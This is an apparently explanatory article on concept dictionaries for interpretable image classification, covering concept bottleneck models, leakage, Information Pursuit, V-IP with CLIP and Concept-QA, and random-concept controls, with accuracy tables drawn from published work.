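# Learned and hand-crafted concept dictionaries for interpretable classification

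## How a classifier can decide by asking questions

A concept dictionary, also called a query dictionary or concept bank, is a fixed, finite list of questions about an input whose answers a classifier can use to predict a class. People can read the questions ("does it have wings?"), and the part of the system that picks the class receives only the answers, not the input itself. If the system labels a photograph "airplane", a user can look up the answers that produced the label. An ordinary neural network has no such answers to look up because it computes the label from pixels through layers of numbers that have no names.

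Experts or prompted language models write the entries of a hand-crafted dictionary without fitting them to the training data. In a learned dictionary, an optimisation procedure chooses or adjusts the entries using data. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) gives the reason for learning them: whoever writes a list may lack the expertise, and may end up with questions that are irrelevant, redundant or not enough for an accurate prediction. It is difficult to establish whether learned dictionaries do better, because the results also depend on how the classifier gets answers to the questions and how it turns those answers into a class.

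### Queries, answers and sufficiency

A query is a function q that takes an input x and returns an answer q(x), and "asking" the query means computing q(x). The answer can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a continuous score, such as 0.83 for "wings"). Thresholding a soft answer gives a hard one. The query budget is the number of queries the classifier may ask before it has to predict.

A dictionary is sufficient if the answers to all its queries predict the class as well as the input itself does. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, put this as an equation over a dictionary Q:

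P(y | x) = P(y | all inputs x′ with q(x′) = q(x) for every q in Q)

If two pictures get the same answers to every question on the list, they must also have the same class probabilities. A list that asks only about colour fails this test for cars and trucks, because a red car and a red truck get the same answers and no classifier can tell them apart from those answers alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

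The simpler way to use a dictionary is to ask every question at once. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a network g turns the image x into a vector of concept scores, one per dictionary entry, and a function f predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Often f is linear, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the explanation is the list of weighted contributions.

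*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of training the pair. Independent training fits g to human concept labels and separately trains f on the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on the scores g produces. Joint training fits both together by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. The smaller λ is, the less training pushes each score to match the concept it is named for, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

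Their main test used the Caltech-UCSD Birds set (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts were 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour, and f was linear. The joint model got 19.9% of test images wrong and the independent model 24.0%, against 17.5% for the standard model trained without concept labels. When the task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The joint model's typical error was 0.418, and the standard model's was 0.441.

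The bottleneck also lets a person intervene. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score and the prediction updates. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, training requires a concept label for every image, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists first among the design's drawbacks.

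### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about the class that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Suppose the soft score for "has stripes" is near 0.9 for zebras and near 0.7 for tigers. Both scores mean yes, but a classifier that uses the exact values can tell the two animals apart, and "it has stripes" no longer explains the decision.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score has more mutual information with the class than its true value has. For example, suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts records that, so training can push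 the information into a score labelled "tumour grade". A clinician who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Leakage is easy to produce on purpose. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft scores for concepts chosen to be useless still gave high accuracy, while accuracy with hard scores fell to about chance.

Parisini and colleagues point out that thresholding scores to yes or no prevents leakage in a CBM with independent training, because its classifier f learned only from true concepts. Thresholding protects less when the classifier learns from predicted answers, because it can still pick up regularities in the answering model's mistakes. Each query then passes at most one bit, however.

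In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against removing leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always insufficient and an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. With only 22 bird concepts, his independent CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and still responded properly to corrections. This is a good argument for allowing leakage when the goal is a usable model, but it also means that we can't tell much from accuracy alone about whether a model relied on the named concepts.

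### Information Pursuit

Information Pursuit (IP) asks one question at a time and lets each answer decide the next question, as a good player does in Twenty Questions. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced it in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned it into a general method for interpretable prediction in their 2022 paper. Their ideal is the strategy that needs the fewest queries on average while keeping the class probabilities close to what the full input would give. Finding that strategy is NP-complete, which in practice means out of reach for any sizeable dictionary, so IP is greedy. It takes the query with the highest mutual information with the class Y, given the answers so far:

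next query = the q in Q that maximises I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

The procedure stops when one class is probable enough or when no remaining question would add much information. The explanation is the chain of questions and answers, and a user can watch the class probabilities shift after each answer. In a CBM, the explanation is static and every image gets the same questions.

Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the class before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*). Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures this uncertainty in bits.

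CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has four vehicle classes (airplane, car, ship, truck) and six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). If all ten are equally likely, the starting entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The query "is it a vehicle?" gets a yes with probability 0.4, which leaves four classes and 2 bits of entropy, and a no with probability 0.6, which leaves six classes and 2.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.58 = 2.35 bits, so the query reduces entropy by 3.32 − 2.35 = 0.97 bits on average. The query "is it a ship?" reduces it by only 0.47 bits. The most any yes/no query can achieve on average is 1 bit, which here requires splitting the classes five against five.

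The next question depends on the answer. After a yes, "does it travel on roads?" splits the four vehicles into two pairs and gives one bit of information. After a no, that question gives no information, but "does it have hooves?" gives 0.92 bits because it separates deer and horse from the other four animals.

Three yes/no answers have only 2³ = 8 possible patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so some inputs need at least four questions. In the scheme just begun, all four vehicles and the two hoofed animals need three questions and the remaining four animals need four, an average of 3.4. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2022) proved that greedy selection averages between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 questions, here between 3.32 and 4.32, provided the dictionary holds every yes/no question whose answer the class determines. Real dictionaries hold a tiny fraction of those questions, and nobody has proved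 a comparable guarantee for them. These counts also apply only to hard answers. A soft answer can take many values, and in principle a single one could separate all ten classes, so a budget of ten soft queries is a much looser constraint than ten hard ones.

Surplus queries do little harm under this rule. Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, note that once the classifier knows the answer to "tiny?" for a bird, "small?" adds almost nothing, and that "is the car red?" provides zero bits when every picture shows a bird. They say the same of queries that name a class. With 200 equally likely species, "is it a Blue Jay?" provides only 0.05 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify the species, but it provides a full bit once only two species remain and one is the Blue Jay. A dictionary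 that contains class names can therefore let the classifier finish by asking for the answer directly. Greedy selection also cannot make up for a useful query that is missing from the dictionary.

### Variational Information Pursuit

Computing mutual information needs a model of how all the answers and the class vary together. The 2022 system learned one and sampled from it before every question, which took about 47 seconds per question on images of handwritten digits. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, removed that step and brought the time down to 0.11 seconds. Their method, V-IP, trains two networks. The querier takes a history S, meaning the questions and answers so far, and picks the next query q. The classifier takes the history with the new answer added and outputs class probabilities P̂. Training adjusts both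 networks to minimise

E over X and S of KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P̂(Y | q(X), S) ), where q is the querier's choice for S

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. With labelled images, minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The reason this recovers IP is short. For any history s, the information that the image holds about the class splits in two:

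I(X; Y | s) = I(q(X); Y | s) + I(X; Y | q(X), s)

The left side does not depend on the query. When the classifier's probabilities are correct, the expected KL divergence equals the last term, the information still missing after the answer. Minimizing it therefore maximizes the information gained, which is IP's rule. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function, which is only approximately true of real networks, and that the training histories include every history that would arise under IP. Measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against number of questions, V-IP scored 0.716 on the bird data set, compared with 0.736 for the older sampling method, and it scored higher than that method on two of the other four data sets.

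Training can't cover every possible history, because a dictionary of 312 queries has 2³¹² subsets, and hardly any of them will come up in use. Training therefore starts with random histories, each made by drawing a number k between zero and the dictionary size and then choosing k queries at random. Later it switches to biased sampling, in which the current querier builds the histories, so that the networks train on the sequences they will produce in use. At test time the system stops after a fixed number of queries, when the probability of the top class passes a set threshold, or when further answers no longer reduce the entropy.

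### Answers from CLIP

The bird experiments relied on human annotations to train a network that answers the queries. CLIP makes it possible to do without them. It is a model that maps images and texts into one vector space, trained on a large collection of captioned pictures so that matching pairs lie close together. Chan and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, answer a query by embedding the image and the phrase, scaling both vectors to length one and taking their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

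q(x) = cos(image embedding of x, text embedding of the phrase)

They then subtract the mean over the training set and divide by the standard deviation, so a positive score is above the training average. The score is a soft answer, and Kolek and colleagues describe applying a threshold to it to decide whether a concept is present.

A cosine measures how much an image resembles a concept, and an image can resemble a concept that isn't present in it. In the 2023 paper, one CIFAR-10 airplane scored +0.19 for "a nest", and the system classified it as a ship. When the researchers changed only that score to −1, the system classified it as an airplane. Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a score tracks whether the named concept is actually present. A classifier can be accurate even when its scores have low concept faithfulness.

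### Three sources of a difference in accuracy

If a system with a learned dictionary beats one with a hand-crafted dictionary, the cause may be better questions, better answers to them, or a stronger classifier on top. The V-IP paper includes results that help separate these causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained unconstrained "black-box" networks on the full set of answers, and list the accuracy of black boxes that see the raw input. They trained the raw-input network for CIFAR-10 themselves and took the news and bird accuracies from earlier papers.

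| Data set and queries | V-IP, after stopping | V-IP, all answers | Black box, all answers | Black box, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 1,000 "does this word occur?" queries | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 86.5% |
| Birds, 312 attributes | 75.2% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 49 image patches | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Stopping early lowers accuracy by one to four points, and V-IP's classifier is within a point of the black box that sees the same answers. The large drops in accuracy are between the last two columns. For news, a computer can check without error whether a word occurs, so wrong answers can't explain the 15-point gap. Much of it must come from the questions ignoring word order, though the raw-text model was also a large pretrained one. The image patches together make up the whole picture, so by construction they lose no information, but they explain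 little because a patch has no name. For birds, the 6.4-point gap could come from missing attributes or from wrong answers about the listed ones, and the two can't be separated using these figures.

Wrong answers can make a query much less informative. If a model answers "is it a vehicle?" incorrectly for one image in ten in every class, the value of the same query drops from 0.97 bits to 0.51. The choice of classifier also matters. A neural network can represent a class that depends on whether two answers agree, but a linear classifier cannot, because it only adds up the evidence from each answer.

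Published comparisons often change all of these at once. Using CLIP to answer about 30 queries per image, Chan and colleagues' V-IP reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10, while a label-free CBM (one that needs no human concept labels) reached 86.4%. On birds, V-IP reached 63.6% and the CBM 74.3%. The two systems used different question lists, scored concepts differently and had different classifiers (a neural network for V-IP and a linear one for the CBM). Chan and colleagues attribute the bird result to CLIP's weakness on fine detail, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. To test the dictionary itself, a comparison has to change only the questions and keep the answering method, the classifier, the number of entries and the budget the same. The usual baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings without readable questions.

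## Lists written by experts and by language models

For early image concept dictionaries, people wrote the attributes and labeled each photograph by hand. Around 2022, researchers began using a language model to write the list and a vision-language model to label the images. They kept testing on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), so birds are the best case for following how the lists changed.

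### The CUB attributes

CUB's attribute list has 312 yes/no entries in 28 groups, including 15 entries for belly colour (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Wah and colleagues took the species names from an online field guide and found the photographs through Flickr. Koh and colleagues describe the attributes as concepts that birders use, and Chan and colleagues call them "expert-defined".

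Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made the labels, which Chan and colleagues also wrongly call "expert-labeled". A single worker labeled each photograph, marking every attribute as present or absent and giving a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite).

Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, they labeled every crow as having black wings. Koh and colleagues then dropped the attributes that too few species had, which left 112 of the 312.

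The vote corrects a mistake by a single worker, but it also gives each species one set of 112 answers and applies it to every photograph of that species. A crow whose wings are out of the frame is still labelled as having black wings. If females look different from males and make up a minority of a species' photographs, they are labelled with the males' colours.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the workers' original ones and found that they agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement is still only 84% when the worker was fully certain, so hesitant workers can't be the main cause of the disagreements. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked the attribute as present but the voted label was absent.

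A model that answered from the photograph exactly as the workers did would have a concept accuracy of about 82%, measured against the voted labels. Koh and colleagues' models reached about 97%. Some of that gap may be worker error, since a careful observer could agree with the vote more often than a hurried one. But nobody can see wings that are out of the frame, so the models must partly recognise the species, or something close to it, and infer the attributes that usually go with it.

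Saralajew and colleagues found direct evidence of this shortcut. They trained a model that computed each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to a place in the photograph. With voted labels, the patch lay near the right body part for 80% of the head attributes they tested, but for only 18% of the body attributes. The model often scored attributes of the body, wings or tail from a patch on the head, which is the best part for telling species apart. With the workers' per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

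They also trained classifiers directly on the workers' answers for the 112 attributes to measure how well the attributes predict the species. The best one identified 37.5% of test birds correctly, while Koh and colleagues' independent model reached 76% from the photographs. The attributes could support accuracy above 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and yes-or-no answers omit gradations that an image model can detect. Still, the low result makes it hard to credit the full 76% to the 112 named attributes.

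The same problem affects the bird experiments on human correction. Koh and colleagues corrected a whole group of attributes at a time, such as everything about wing colour, and only where the bird part was visible. Correcting several groups raised accuracy substantially. But the "true" values came from the majority vote, so each correction also passed on some information about the species. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

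One result from Koh and colleagues does favour written attributes. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with one type of place for each species during training and a different one at test time. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute like black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily have this effect.

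### Label-free CBM

Collecting 312 answers for each of 11,788 photographs is feasible for one data set of birds, but not for ImageNet, which has more than a million images. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues published Label-free CBM, which replaces both the human list and the human labels. Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) reuse its lists in *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models* and describe how it makes them. For every class, it uses three prompts to get GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to list the features that matter most for recognising the class, the things that usually appear around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.

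A series of filters then removes phrases from the pooled answers that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or for things that don't occur in the training images. For birds, 208 phrases remained.

The next step fits a layer of concept scores. A pretrained image network turns the picture x into an embedding f(x), and a matrix W_c turns the embedding into one score per phrase, W_c f(x). CLIP supplies the targets, in the form of a table of its similarity scores for every training image and every phrase. Training adjusts W_c until each phrase's score rises and falls across the training images as CLIP's score does. The loss is a cosine similarity between cubed values, which gives the most weight to images with extreme scores. Finally, a linear classifier W_F learns to predict the class by minimising

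classification loss + λ [ (1 − α) ½ ‖W_F‖ + α Σ |entries of W_F| ]

where ‖W_F‖ measures the overall size of the weights. The last term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Chan and colleagues report that Oikarinen's group set λ so that the model uses 25 to 35 concepts.

The extra layer is useful because the image network can be one already trained on the data set's own images. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a network captures finer detail than CLIP does. This may partly explain why Label-free CBM did better on birds than their own system, which used CLIP's scores directly. Label-free CBM reached 72.0% on ImageNet and 43.7% on Places365, a set of scene photographs.

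*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this design. The class scores are W_F W_c f(x), and W_F W_c is a single matrix W, so the whole model is a linear classifier W f(x) on the embedding. If the list has more phrases than the embedding has dimensions, W_F can in principle undo W_c and reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the phrases are. The penalty on the weights is the only obstacle to this. ImageNet's list is long enough, with 4,523 phrases against the 2,048 dimensions of an embedding from ResNet-50, a common image network. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with random strings as concepts, so high accuracy from such a model is weak evidence that its list is good.

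### LaBo

LaBo, short for "Language in a Bottle", came from Yue Yang and colleagues at about the same time. It starts with far more phrases, and an optimiser chooses among them. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-3 first describes each class in response to several general prompts. T5, another language model, then extracts short phrases from the descriptions. If a phrase contains the name of a class, LaBo replaces the name with a broader category or drops the phrase. The pools contain 24,960 phrases for 102 kinds of flower and 46,845 for 101 human actions.

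For each class, LaBo then selects a fixed number of phrases by maximising a function F with two parts. Discriminability is higher for phrases that help tell the class from the others, and coverage is higher when the chosen phrases together represent most of the pool's meaning. F is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: if A is part of a larger set B, adding a phrase c to A increases F at least as much as adding it to B,

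F(A ∪ {c}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {c}) − F(B)

Once "red crown" is on the list, "reddish head" adds little. A linear classifier takes CLIP's similarity scores for the chosen phrases directly as input.

GPT-3 wrote LaBo's phrases, but an optimisation step selected among them using the training images and their class labels, so the dictionary is partly learned. This makes LaBo's accuracy hard to use as evidence for either learned or hand-crafted dictionaries. Tapli and colleagues quote 81.0% on birds and 84.0% on ImageNet from the LaBo paper, both well above Label-free CBM. However, LaBo also used a large version of CLIP, which alone could account for much of the difference.

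### V-IP with prompted queries

Chan and colleagues, who combined prompted lists with V-IP, used one prompt for every data set: "List the useful visual attributes (and their values)" of an image category, with the class name filled in. For the Blue Jay, GPT-3's reply included the line "Size: Medium", which a simple rule turned into the query "medium size". Pooling the replies for all 200 species gave 518 phrases.

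Their most useful experiment compares the GPT-3 list with CUB's own 312 attributes. CLIP answered both sets of queries, and the same kind of network learned to choose among them, so little changed except the list. Accuracy was similar for the first 16 questions, but after 96 questions V-IP was about 7 percentage points more accurate with the GPT-3 list. It asked mainly about colours when using the CUB list, but also asked about bill shapes and patterns such as "mottled pattern" when using the GPT-3 list. The advantage may come from the length of the GPT-3 list rather than from better questions, since that list was two thirds longer and the advantage appeared only late in the sequence, when a longer list has more useful questions left. CLIP may also handle GPT-3's wording better.

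V-IP's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of CLIP. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 15 questions, V-IP reached 96% with a large CLIP image encoder and 79% with a small one. Changing the sentence templates for the phrases given to CLIP made little difference.

Chan and colleagues also checked CLIP's answers against the CUB labels. Using the yes/no score threshold that worked best on separate data, they found 88.2% agreement on the test images. Most of the correct answers are "no". If a typical bird has about one attribute from each of the 28 groups, only 9% of the 312 answers are "yes", and a system that always answered "no" would score about 91%.

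### From CLIP scores to yes/no answers

Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) argue that CLIP's soft answers make V-IP's explanations unreadable, even when the list is good. By their criterion, a user who reads the questions and answers so far should be able to tell whether any other picture would have received the same answers. "Mammal: yes" passes this test. In one of their ImageNet examples, the first answer was −1.35 for "ingredients label", and a user can't tell which other pictures would get that score. Later in the same chain, after narrowing the animal down to a bison, a bighorn sheep or an Arabian camel, V-IP asked about "shrimp". In another example, when choosing between a great white shark and a tiger shark, it asked about a mahout (an elephant driver) and a shaggy mane. The answers brought its confidence in the great white to over 80%.

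Thresholding CLIP's scores doesn't solve the problem because the resulting answers are often wrong. The researchers labelled at least 2,000 image–phrase pairs per data set themselves, sampled so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common among the systems' answers. On birds, thresholded CLIP scores matched these labels 56% of the time.

So they trained a small network, Concept-QA, to answer "Is this concept present in the image?". It needs training labels, and they made these from two models. For each class y and concept C, they asked GPT whether C is salient for recognising y. If the reply was "no", the label for every image of that class was 0. If it was "yes" or "depends", the label was CLIP's score for the image, rescaled so that the image's best-matching phrase gets 1 and its worst gets 0. In symbols,

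label(x, y, C) = P_GPT(C | y) × P_CLIP(C | x)

where P_GPT is 0 or 1. For a picture of a tiger, "a garment" gets 0 without anyone consulting the picture. "White" depends on CLIP, because some tigers have white fur. Concept-QA then learns to predict these labels from CLIP's embeddings of the image and the phrase, without seeing the class. In use, a threshold turns its output into a yes or no.

Concept-QA's answers were right 80% of the time on birds and 87% on ImageNet, where thresholded CLIP scores were right 55% of the time. The gain is smaller on the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the system finds. On birds, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

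Chattopadhyay and colleagues then ran V-IP with these answers on the Label-free CBM lists:

| Data set | Phrases in list | Average questions asked | Accuracy after stopping | Accuracy, all answers | Linear probe on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 208 | 24.7 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 21.3 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 49.6 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.2% |
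| Places365 | 2,207 | 32.1 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 55.1% |

On all five data sets, V-IP needed fewer yes/no answers from Concept-QA than CLIP scores to reach a given accuracy, except at the low end on CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because a CLIP score can carry much more information than a one-bit answer. The improvement must come from the training rather than the yes/no format, since V-IP also did worse with thresholded CLIP scores than with Concept-QA.

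The formula for the labels suggests how. A network that minimises this loss perfectly outputs the average label for the image, which is

P_CLIP(C | x) × Σ over y of P(y | x) P_GPT(C | y)

The sum is the probability that the image belongs to a class for which GPT labelled the concept salient. Concept-QA can therefore do well by recognising the class and reproducing GPT's label for it, much as Koh and colleagues' models could do well by recognising the species. Its "yes" to "red legs" may partly mean that the image looks like a species with red legs. This makes the answers more useful for classification, and they are often correct, but inferring red legs from the species is different from detecting them in the image.

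The argument for hard answers is still good, because a person can check a "yes" but not a −1.35. However, its strength depends on how accurate the answers are. If Concept-QA's 80% accuracy held for the questions V-IP selects, an average bird explanation of about 25 answers would contain five wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, Concept-QA answered "no" to whether a shark lives near water, and V-IP used several questions to check whether the animal was a snake.

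Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested BLIP2, a 2023 vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, as a general question-answering alternative to Concept-QA. It matched Concept-QA on ImageNet and did better on scenes, but it answered only 70% of the bird questions correctly. It also took 1.52 seconds per question, compared with 0.04 for Concept-QA, so it was too slow for training V-IP on ImageNet.

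### Lists and answers in 2026

Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make the list more reliable by giving the language model reference text. They collect descriptions of each class from reference sites and then ask GPT-3.5-Turbo, already an old model by then, to describe the class "based on the knowledge below".

Their system, CoAt-CBM, also computes its scores in a new way, with a trainable vector for each phrase that sets the weight of each image patch. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted patches and CLIP's embedding of the phrase. During training, an extra loss term raises the scores of the phrases written for the image's class above those of all other phrases. This supervision is per class, as in the CUB vote.

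CoAt-CBM correctly identified 89.1% of the birds, compared with 85.5% for a linear probe on the same CLIP encoder. A model that uses a written list of concepts can evidently be very accurate. The next table compares this result with those of earlier systems.

| System | List | Source of answers | Bird accuracy | Linear probe on the same CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, 2020 | 112 CUB attributes | Network trained on voted labels | 80.1% | – |
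| Label-free CBM, 2023 | 208 GPT-3 phrases | Layer fitted to CLIP scores | 74.3% | – |
| LaBo, 2023 | GPT-3 phrases, selected per class | CLIP scores | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| V-IP, 2023 | 518 GPT-3 phrases | CLIP scores | 65%, 50 questions | 80.0% |
| V-IP with Concept-QA, 2024 | 208 GPT-3 phrases | Trained yes/no network | 67.0%, 24.7 questions on average | 80.0% |
| CoAt-CBM, 2026 | GPT-3.5 phrases from reference texts | Trained attention over patches | 89.1% | 85.5% |

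The rows differ in too many ways for the table to rank the lists. Published figures for a single system also vary. Zhong and colleagues report 79.0% for Label-free CBM on birds, almost five points more than its own paper does. Caltech warns on the data set's web page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on some of the test photographs.

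Zhong and colleagues learned more about the concepts when they used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, to check whether each image's highest-scoring phrases fit the image. For CoAt-CBM on birds, GPT-4o accepted 72.5% of the phrases, compared with only 37.6% without the extra loss term, yet species accuracy barely changed (89.1% with the term and 88.5% without it). On CIFAR-10, the classifier without the term was 98.4% accurate even though GPT-4o accepted only 9.9% of its phrases. Adding the term raised that share to 89.6% and accuracy to 98.5%.

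They also tested the reference texts separately, by keeping plain CLIP scores and changing only the list. The share of phrases that GPT-4o judged as fitting rose from 31.7% to 36.1% on birds, and from 10.2% to 40.8% on photographs of skin diseases. GPT-3.5 probably contained less information about skin diseases than about birds, so the texts had more to add. GPT-4o's judgments are imperfect, but they were used for both lists.

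### What a written list offers and where it fails

People can read a written list before anyone trains a model on it. The 208 bird phrases include "a thin, black bill" and "red legs", which anyone can look for in a photograph. They also include "fast, erratic flight patterns", which a birder could quickly delete because a photograph can't show them.

Tapli and colleagues propose an automatic version of this check. For each image, they take the 100 phrases that a vision-language model scores highest, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. A low value means that a few phrases stand out, and the maximum for 100 phrases is ln 100 = 4.61. GPT-3's phrases for Places365 got 3.08, which is equivalent to about 22 equally likely phrases. The human-written bird attributes in CUB got 4.31, or about 74 phrases, only slightly better than the 4.49 that a list of Roman law terms got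 on the same birds. This is more likely because the vision-language model can't tell fine bird attributes apart than because the attributes are irrelevant. The score therefore depends on both the list and the model, so Tapli and colleagues advise assessing a list separately for each model.

Users can also correct a written list or easily replace it. Tapli and colleagues give the example of a haematologist who writes her own list of features for classifying blood cells. The phrase "red legs" means the same thing in any data set, whereas a learned vector may need a new interpretation for each one. But Chan and colleagues standardise CLIP's scores relative to the training set, so the same photograph can score above average for "red legs" in one collection and below average in another.

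Non-visual phrases are a persistent problem. Chan and colleagues list them among the limits of their method, even though their prompt asked for visual attributes. These phrases are worse than useless because CLIP scores them anyway. If "fast, erratic flight patterns" happens to score high for swallows, the classifier will use it, and the explanation will mention something nobody could have seen in the image.

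How much redundancy matters depends on the classifier. Label-free CBM failed to generalise to new images when Chan and colleagues gave it their unfiltered list of 518 bird phrases. V-IP reached 65% with the same list and did about as well with the filtered one. A filtering rule such as the 30-character limit can also remove good phrases along with bad ones.

Missing concepts are harder to notice because a reader can judge only the phrases that are there. The gap to a linear probe gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. With all 208 answers, Concept-QA and V-IP were 9 points below the probe on birds, but only half a point below it on CIFAR-10, where general knowledge about cats and trucks is enough. Wrong answers also contribute to the bird gap, so it overstates what the list lacks.

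The result also depends on which language model the researchers use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found GPT-3.5 ineffective at judging which concepts matter for which bird, so they switched to GPT-4 for the bird data set only. When they used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, instead, the accuracy of their training labels for birds fell from 79% to 62%. On CIFAR-100, switching to Llama 2 raised the accuracy from 79% to 84%.

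## Random words and random directions as a control

To test how much a list of concepts contributes to accuracy, researchers replace it with a meaningless list of the same length and retrain the classifier. If accuracy stays the same, it can't depend on what the phrases mean. They have tried random English words, random strings of letters and random directions in embedding space. With enough entries and soft answers, all three classify images about as well as real concepts do.

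### The experiments

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this control on the CUB bird dataset in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. In the ordinary version, GPT-3 listed visual features for each species, CLIP scored every photograph against every phrase, and a linear classifier predicted the species from the scores. The control replaced the GPT-3 features with phrases of one to five words picked at random from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using the GPT-3 attributes. Cutting the random list to 256 phrases reduced accuracy only slightly, but with 64 phrases accuracy dropped sharply, far below that of the GPT-3 attributes.

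A third list combined random colours with the word "wings", as in "red wings" or "yellow wings". These phrases describe birds, but they did better than random words only in a short list and worse in a long one. Their embeddings lie close together, so each new phrase measures almost the same thing as the last, while the embeddings of random words point in many directions. Variety therefore matters more than relevance in a long list. These results led Yan and colleagues to develop a method for finding short lists of useful attributes.

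Tapli and colleagues made 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters for a test on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and linear CBMs again exceeded 85% accuracy. A linear probe on the same image embeddings reached 91.3%. In one example, the top five concepts in the explanation included "jurisprudentes", "fifth" and "record".

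In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used no text. They drew random directions in the embedding space of a CLIP image encoder, used each image's dot product with a direction as a "concept score", and trained only the linear classifier on top. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. CBMs whose concepts came from GPT-3, a database of general knowledge, or a collection of images with labelled concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. The pattern was similar on images of birds, CIFAR-10 and synthetic pictures of shapes.

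They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the original embedding from the random scores, and its error shrank steadily as they added directions. The scores therefore contain most of the information in the embedding, even though they mean nothing to a person.

### Why meaningless scores are enough

Let a be an image embedding with d numbers. A dictionary with K entries has a matrix P with one direction per row, and the vector of soft scores is c = Pa. A linear classifier W then computes class scores

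W c = W P a

As with Label-free CBM, the two matrices multiply into one. Suppose V is the best linear classifier on the embedding itself. If K is at least d and the rows of P point in enough different directions, P has a pseudoinverse P⁺ with P⁺P equal to the identity matrix. Choosing W = VP⁺ then gives

W P a = V P⁺ P a = V a

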